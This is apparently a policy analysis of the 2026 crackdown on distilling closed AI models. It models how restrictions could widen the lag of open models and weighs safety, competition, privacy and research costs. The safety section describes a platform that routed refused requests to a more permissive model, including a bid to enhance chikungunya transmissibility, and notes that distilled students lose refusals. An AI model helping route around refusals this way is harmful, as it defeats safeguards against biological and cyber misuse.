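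Open-model developers kept releasing new models in the second half of 2026. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. The French company Mistral had released the weights of Mistral Large 4 by the end of October. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November and GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

Kimi K3 came within five points of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that K3 was released only 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taken at face value, K3's benchmark results suggest it had caught up with the American frontier, but the article disputes that conclusion. Because K3 was released before the defences tightened in September, its results show how close open models were before the crackdown but can't show how well they coped with it.

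Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative. Raschka estimated its lag in early December at 93 days, no more than open models' usual lag before the crackdown. GLM-5.4 is a stopgap built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, customers would get much of what they might have expected from the larger GLM-5.5. The delay to GLM-5.5 would still matter, because the same design might make a larger model even better.

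The safeguards could still slow open models. Moonshot and Z.ai probably did much of the work on their autumn models before September, and they could keep using any answers they had already saved from closed models. If the crackdown widens the gap, the effect should be easier to see in models released in 2027.

### What longer intervals do to the gap

A published model does not improve while the frontier moves on, so the gap widens whenever open developers take longer to release the next one. Let L be the number of months by which an open model trails the frontier on its release day, and I the number of months until the next release. After s months the model trails by L + s. The average gap over the whole interval is

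(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ (L + s) ds = L + I/2,

and the gap is widest just before the next release, at L + I. The formula assumes that the frontier advances steadily, although in practice it moves in jumps.

If L is 3 months, close to Raschka's estimate for K3.1 Pro, a release every six months gives an average gap of 6 months and a maximum of 9. A release every twelve months raises these to 9 and 15. The change Moonshot fears would therefore add three months to the average gap and six to the maximum, whatever the value of L.

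This calculation is generous to Moonshot because it assumes that K4 would still trail by only three months at release. To achieve that, Moonshot would have to use the extra half-year to make a better model than it had planned. If a chip shortage delayed the same model from January to July 2027, K4 would be nine months behind at release. But the calculation ignores the improved versions that Moonshot releases between its major models, such as K3.1 Pro, which came less than four months after K3.

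The open-closed gap depends on the best open model from any developer, so a delay at one company matters less when others are also releasing models. If n equally good developers spread their releases evenly, a new model appears every I/n months and the average gap is L + I/(2n). The table shows the result when L is 3 months and all developers slow down together.

| Number of developers | Average gap, one release every 6 months each | Average gap, one release every 12 months each | Increase |
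|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 3.75 months | 4.5 months | 0.75 months |

Some developers are better than others, but even the weaker ones limit how much one developer's delays widen the gap. Suppose that each new Moonshot model starts three months behind the frontier, and that frequent releases by other companies keep the next-best open model 5.5 months behind. Moonshot's model is then the best open one for only two and a half months. After that, the gap stays at 5.5 months until Moonshot's next release, whether the interval between its releases is six months or twelve. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve raises the average gap from about 5.0 to 5.2 months, or by roughly eight days.

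The other companies may not keep to their schedules, since the rule on rented chips covers all Chinese developers. Staggered releases also don't offset an increase in L, however many developers there are. If all the developers lose access to the same teacher model and each new model starts two months further behind, the gap is two months wider at all times.

### How much further behind would new models start?

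In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but they didn't say how many months it saves. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation stopped entirely, according to Cornelißen, who again cites The Information. By that estimate, ending distillation could add three to six months to the lag.

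DeepSeek's researchers are better placed than most outsiders to judge how Chinese developers use closed models. But they were guessing about something that had not happened, and nobody can check the guess without knowing how they made it. Their estimate covered only distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a similar figure of "up to nine months" in the headline, but lists export controls and the state of Chinese chip technology alongside the crackdown.

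A rough calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get several times as much out of its computing power. Call this multiplier m. Suppose that "effective" computing power at the frontier, which counts both more chips and better methods, grows by a factor g each year. A developer that loses the multiplier falls back by the time the frontier takes to grow by a factor of m, which is

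ΔL = 12 × log(m) / log(g) months.

With g = 10, a round number chosen for illustration, multipliers of 2, 3 and 5 correspond to 3.6, 5.7 and 8.4 months. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months implies a multiplier between 1.8 and 3.2. That is roughly compatible with Epoch AI's guess, but both are still loose guesses.

Under the same formula, a partial loss may do little damage. If a developer replaces Claude with Gemini or an open teacher and its multiplier drops from 3 to 2.5, it loses 12 × log(1.2) / log(10) ≈ 0.95 months. It would lose the full 5.7 months only if it found no useful substitute.

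Beren thinks distillation matters much less than reinforcement learning, which implies a much smaller multiplier. Beren adds that American companies also depend on teachers, in their case human experts whom they pay through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could do the same if they had to. Beren also mentions a recent Microsoft model that reportedly learned to reason from scratch, but doubts that Microsoft could have removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because such traces are now all over the internet. A multiplier of 1.2 would roughly match Beren's position, and losing it would set open models back by about one month.

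### A single setback or a growing gap?

In this calculation, losing a teacher is a single setback. The developer drops back by ΔL months and then follows the frontier at the new distance, because its own computing power and methods still improve as fast as everyone else's. Restrictions on chips can have a lasting effect on that rate of improvement. If k is the frontier's advantage in computing power, the lag is

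L = 12 × log(k/m) / log(g) months.

Blocking distillation can reduce m no lower than 1, but k, the frontier's advantage, can keep growing. If k grew by half every year, the lag would grow by 12 × log(1.5) / log(10) ≈ 2.1 months a year, even if nothing else changed.

Epoch AI sees reasons to expect that advantage to grow over the next few years. American companies are building enormous data centres, while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold back Chinese companies. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. The longer-term outlook is less certain because China may learn to make better chips.

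Losing access to closed models could also keep widening the gap if those models become important for AI research. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, which may widen the gap even if their advantage in computing power stays the same. Alibaba reportedly used Claude for engineering and research as well as for training data. If a developer without such help makes eleven months of progress in the time the frontier makes twelve, it falls another month behind each year.

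However, the further an open developer falls behind, the more it can learn from any closed-model answers it still obtains. Answers that would hardly help a developer three months behind could be very useful to one a year behind, so even a small supply would make the gap grow more slowly.

The effect of cutting off distillation also depends on whether frontier models keep improving. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and help from American models. They give distillation particular attention because its influence may be large and it is comparatively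 easy to fix.

During a slowdown, a developer that could still distill the best American models would be trying to match a fixed level of capability and could train on the outputs of models that had already reached it, while a developer without access would have to reach that level by itself. Blocking distillation might therefore do more to preserve the American lead during a slowdown than the estimates for an advancing frontier suggest.

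### Three scenarios

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. In their shared baseline, open-model developers together release a better model every three months (I = 3), and each new model trails the closed frontier by three months on its release day (L = 3). The gap therefore grows from three months at one release to six just before the next, which matches the current lag in the DeepSeek researchers' estimate.

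- **Leaky:** OpenAI and Anthropic keep most distillers out, but at least one equally strong provider does not. Distillers lose a little time by switching, which adds half a month to L.
- **Tight:** All the leading American providers block most distillation. Developers still have open teachers, weaker closed models and conversations bought from resellers. This adds two months to L.
- **All providers closed:** Distillers cannot get new answers from any closed model that is better than the best open one. This adds 4.5 months to L, the middle of the range from DeepSeek's researchers.

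The last two columns show what would happen if a chip shortage also doubled the time between better open models, from three months to six. All figures are in months.

| Scenario | L | Average gap | Worst gap | Average gap with chip shortage | Worst gap with chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Leaky | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Tight | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
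| All providers closed | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

On these numbers, a leaky crackdown widens the average gap less than the chip shortage, which adds 1.5 months in every row. Closing every provider widens it three times as much as the shortage does. The chip columns may be too optimistic because they leave L unchanged. A developer short of chips would probably release fewer and worse models, particularly if it also had to replace a closed teacher with data it generated itself.

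According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI models can handle doubles about every four months. If that continues, a closed model that is d months ahead can handle tasks 2^(d/4) times as long. They would be about 2.2 times as long at the starting point, 2.4 in the leaky scenario, 3.1 in the tight one and 4.8 with all providers closed.

A nine-month gap would be large but not unprecedented. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. Even in the scenario with all providers closed, Chinese developers would be no further behind than they have been before, unless the gap kept growing.

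As of early December 2026, the leaky scenario fits best, because distillers could still turn to Gemini, according to The Information. If Google keeps them out, the tight scenario will become more realistic. The estimate for that scenario is the least certain of the three, because nobody has measured how well open teachers and purchased conversations can replace a closed model in training a frontier-sized student.

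## Who gains and who loses if the channel closes?

If nobody could distill closed models without permission, the owners of the best ones would gain most. Chinese open developers would lose, and so would many people who had broken no rule, including researchers, small firms outside China and customers who rely on cheap open models. There are strong arguments for stopping fraud and the secret forwarding of customers' data, but the case for stopping all unauthorised distillation is weaker because most of the arguments apply only to some of the people who do it.

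### Abilities without safeguards

The main public-interest argument for closing the channel is safety. A closed provider can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but a student model trained on its model's answers may gain the abilities without the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding skills while learning little of their teacher's safety training, which could make cyberattacks easier. Anthropic also found that dangerous abilities can transfer through data that contains little about them. If this finding is right, a provider cannot make its model safe to distill just by refusing dangerous questions.

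People look for models that refuse less. Anthropic describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform's developers had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. One user was seeking funding to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The competitor's model may not have been open or distilled, but the case shows that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when a capable and more permissive one is available.

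The best reply is that closing the channel would not give open models any safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, whichever model it learned from. The safety benefit is therefore a delay. If open models become dangerously good at hacking two months later, defenders have two more months to fix their software. The delay has some value, but closed models leak too. Interconnects points out that a group on Discord gained access to Anthropic's Mythos during its most restricted test, and argues that such breaches spread dangerous abilities far faster than fine-tuning a model with over a trillion parameters.

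*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the risk before Congress adopts broad restrictions. One question for the study is whether existing open models already help an attacker as much as a newly distilled one would. If they do, the restrictions would add little safety; if not, Sokhansanj accepts that stronger measures could be justified.

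### Who would pay for frontier research?

A company that spends heavily on a new model needs time to earn the money back before cheaper competitors catch up. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns an extra $200 million a month until an open model matches it. If that takes four months, the company earns $800 million and falls $200 million short of its costs. If it takes six, the company earns $1.2 billion and can afford to develop another model. Fedasiuk calls the Chinese developers' conduct "free-riding backed by industrial policy" and compares it with China's approach to steel, solar panels and shipbuilding.

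Distillation has not deterred investors so far. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of all the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, when large-scale distillation was already public knowledge. Axios adds that the technology industry's new enthusiasm for open models is putting pressure on the promised returns, so the incentive to invest could still weaken later. But an open model that was not distilled from Claude would push down Anthropic's prices just as effectively. Fedasiuk accepts this, and argues that the United States has an interest in protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from theft but not from competition.

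Patent law deals with a similar conflict by giving inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work. A complete block on distillation would protect closed models indefinitely without requiring their owners to publish anything.

### Chip controls and the Chinese military

CNAS describes distillation as one of three ways China tries to overcome American chip controls, alongside obtaining computing power by other means and industrial espionage. Distillation in effect lets Chinese developers borrow computing power from American data centres. CNAS also worries about who uses the resulting models, and reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek.

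The Chinese government sees the same restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quotes the government's demand that Washington "stop suppressing China's technological development".

Supporters of chip controls have good reason to care about distillation, but it may not deserve to be their top priority. Toner considers several other causes of China's progress at least as important, and warned the Senate that a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example if companies moved staff from detecting Chinese cyberattacks to countering distillation.

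The argument also concerns China rather than open models in general, so on its own it gives no reason to stop a French or American open developer from distilling Claude. The Chinese military can download whatever those developers publish, as supporters of the argument could point out, but that objection applies to every strong open model, including those whose developers never used a closed teacher.

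### Customers' data

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their customers' conversations to Claude, apparently without asking. Many of these customers were not in China. Anthropic says many of the conversations came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and that the practice exposed hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Businesses not involved in distillation can also suffer when someone steals their API keys to reach Claude.

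Closing the channel would remove one motive for companies to pass on customers' data without asking. But customers object to the lack of consent, which would be just as serious if the data had gone to an advertiser. Privacy law could address that without restricting distillation, at least where regulators can reach the companies. Closing the channel would also reduce some honest customers' privacy, since identity checks collect their personal documents.

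### Fewer checks on the leading firms

More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026. It argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition, creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* adds that this reliance concentrates decisions about what people may build and what a model refuses.

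The people making this case have their own interests. Nvidia signed the letter and sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. Amazon and Microsoft host many companies' models, and Foundation Capital invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap ones. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. Anthropic did not sign. Willison was surprised that the letter defended distillation. OpenAI and Google can sign it without contradicting themselves because it also accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction from closed models.

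Supporters of closure can reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete with one another, so a customer who finds Claude too expensive can buy GPT or Gemini. This is a good answer on price as long as the three remain close competitors. It is less reassuring to foreign governments, because all three companies are subject to American law. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed the risk of depending on them, and similar controls on all three companies would leave open models as the main alternative.

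A somewhat wider gap between open and closed models would make little difference to most everyday work, since a model that summarises contracts well today will still do so in six months. It would matter more to people who need the newest abilities, such as those defending computer networks against attackers who have them. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

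Effective restrictions would also give the leading firms a new way to influence how far behind open developers stay. A provider already chooses how much of its model's reasoning to show, which requests to block and which customers to approve. If the restrictions worked, a few companies could widen or narrow the gap by changing those policies, though chips and talent would still matter.

### Competition law

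American law usually lets a company choose its customers, but Henderson and Lemley explain that a company has more legal trouble when it deals only with customers who promise not to compete. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a court rejected the claim that LinkedIn broke competition law by blocking a firm that collected its users' public profiles. But in *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court let customers proceed with a lawsuit alleging that LinkedIn gave better API access to firms that had agreed not to compete with it. AI companies' bans on training competing models look more like the arrangement alleged in *Crowder*.

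The bans also cover more products as the companies enter new markets. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes how Anthropic has moved into several markets for specialised software, where it now competes with customers such as Thomson Reuters. If a legal publisher trains a small contract-reading model on Claude's answers and Anthropic launches a contract reader a year later, a practice that seemed safe at the start may now break Anthropic's ban on building competing products.

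Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum. Coordination between rivals can raise concerns under competition law, and Toner had heard privately that company lawyers advise limiting these exchanges.

The official guidance that CNAS wants on such sharing has a precedent. In 2014, American competition authorities said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not be a concern, because the information was technical and did not include prices. A 2015 law then exempted such sharing from competition claims. Distillation does not fit these rules neatly, because a distiller buys answers instead of planting malware. Sokhansanj also supports a narrow exemption for distillation.

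The exemption's scope matters because the firms could also use these meetings to coordinate against open developers. Telling a competitor that 300 accounts share a stolen card helps it catch fraud. But if the three firms agreed not to sell to a certain open developer, or jointly set the price it must pay, they would look like a cartel. A good exemption would cover sharing evidence about accounts and leave each firm to decide whom to serve.

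### "How the turn tables"

Many people were unsympathetic when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user's reaction, "How the turn tables", a line from *The Office*. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic also faced a case over collecting posts from Reddit.

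American companies distill one another's models too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts how an OpenAI lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said AI companies generally did this to each other and, when pressed, answered "Partly."

Fedasiuk replies that the comparison supports Anthropic, because the authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and got a record settlement, while no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic. This is a fair point about remedies, but it does not explain why a company that trained on other people's work without asking should be able to forbid others to train on its model's answers.

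The authors' case concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, and Fedasiuk's own proposal would punish developers for how they obtained Claude's answers. A consistent rule could let anyone learn from material they acquired honestly, but forbid acquiring it by piracy or fraud. Moonshot's false accounts would break that rule. A start-up that paid for Claude under its own name and trained on the answers would not, although it would still break Anthropic's terms.

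### Researchers and honest customers

Restrictions affect people who have no plan to compete. Toner notes that academics routinely distill closed models for research, and that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. But the rules are hard to follow. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers and found that they varied substantially in strictness. A researcher who uses several models in one study may have to satisfy several sets of rules. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms discourage good-faith research.

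It can be unclear whether a model counts as distilled. In Interconnects, Lambert gives the example of a developer that uses GPT to create training data for a small program that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer runs the program on a large collection of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. GPT produced none of that text, but the new model might not exist without GPT.

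The measures that frustrate distillers also hide a model's reasoning from independent evaluators and safety researchers and block some of their tests. Toner insists that companies should not use intellectual property protection as an excuse to withhold information about risks. For sensitive material, she suggests that outside auditors work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. They could then examine full reasoning traces without exposing them to distillers. But the company would have to let the auditors in, and the arrangement would not help a doctoral student with an unexpected question.

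Some of the burden would remain even if distillation stopped, because the same account checks help providers find fraudsters and hackers. Anthropic has also concluded that it can safely offer its models' best abilities in advanced biology only through programmes for trusted users.

### Would open developers become independent, or stop being open?

Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, whose argument appears in Interconnects, thinks a complete cut-off could eventually make Chinese developers more dangerous competitors. He argues that while they depend on American models, they never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

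ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of how a developer would fare without distillation. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic's September report nor that month's advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names ByteDance among the distillers. The company's experience shows that a Chinese developer can choose to forgo distillation, but that doing so slows its progress.

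Xu's argument holds only if the benefit is large or the time horizon is long. Suppose losing closed teachers sets a developer back three months, but the skills it gains make it 5 per cent faster from then on. It would recover 0.6 months a year and take five years to catch up to where it would have been. In a field that changes this quickly, many American companies would happily accept a five-year advantage, even if they faced a stronger competitor afterwards.

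Open developers might also stop publishing their weights. A developer that has paid experts and used scarce chips to replace Claude's answers has more to lose when competitors distill its model for free. The gap between open and closed models could then widen sharply while Chinese AI as a whole lost little ground. This is still a guess, since Chinese companies were still releasing new open models in November 2026.

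### Licensed distillation

A provider could sell permission to distill. Anthropic could do this without a new law, because its commercial terms, as ConductAtlas records them, forbid training competing models "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues for a legal way to pass abilities from American closed models to American open ones. Western developers already use Chinese models as teachers, and the share of new open-model adaptations built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, similarly called for "an American distillation regime" in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Sequoia and Y Combinator both invest in companies that would benefit.

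Licences would narrow the gap between the frontier and the best open model only if a licensed developer could overtake the best Chinese open model. Suppose the best Chinese model trails the frontier by five months and the best American open model by seven. If a licence saves the American developer three months, its next model trails by four, and the gap shrinks by one month. The scheme would still help the Chinese developers it is meant to exclude, because they could learn from the published model.

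Sequoia Capital leaves open who should qualify for a license, what they should pay and which abilities should stay off limits. The last question may be the hardest, because if Anthropic is right that dangerous abilities can transfer from harmless-looking data, removing biology and hacking from the licensed material would not reliably keep those abilities out of the student model.

### Permission for older models

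Sequoia Capital also asks how far licensed access should trail the frontier. One answer is to let anyone distill a model once it reaches a certain age. Suppose permission comes d months after a closed model's release, an open developer needs t months to train on its answers, and the student ends up as good as its teacher. The student then trails the frontier by d + t months on its release day. A developer that would otherwise trail by L months gains only if d + t is smaller than L, so its new lag is

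min(L, d + t).

The table shows the result when training takes two months.

| Permission comes after | Lag if it would otherwise be 5 months | Lag if it would otherwise be 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 10 months |

Open models are now so close to closed ones that allowing distillation after a six-month delay would not help the best of them. It would, however, keep the gap from growing far beyond eight months, as long as open developers had enough chips to make full use of the older teacher. Closed firms would keep most of their head start but could no longer decide alone how far behind everyone else stayed. A shorter delay would hurt them much more, so they are unlikely to offer one voluntarily.

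### Exemptions for research

A research exemption would hardly affect the gap between open and closed models, because the student models that academics train are usually small. The Frontier Model Forum itself wants to avoid impeding legitimate research. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislation separate good uses from bad than leave that to each company's terms.

Researchers publish their data, so a company could get around the restriction by waiting for a university to release a collection of Claude's answers and training on that. Limiting how many answers researchers can collect would help only a little, because a small, well-chosen collection can teach a student model a good deal. An allowance large enough for serious research might therefore worry a provider.

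### Publicly funded open models

Fedasiuk wants the government to support American open models directly. The proposals include computing time for developers who publish under permissive licences, a Pentagon commitment to buy services built on their models, and a free public collection of training data and tests. The computing time would come through the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility that a government task force expected to cost $2.6 billion over six years.

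That is about $430 million a year for the whole facility, before adding anything for open models. CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Public computing on this scale would therefore help universities and small firms but would not produce a frontier model. The training data and tests could do more for the money, because developers could reuse them without limit and would depend less on closed models for tasks and grading. But the data and tests would help Chinese developers as much as American ones. A government trying to narrow the open-closed gap could accept that, but one mainly trying to stay ahead of China might not.
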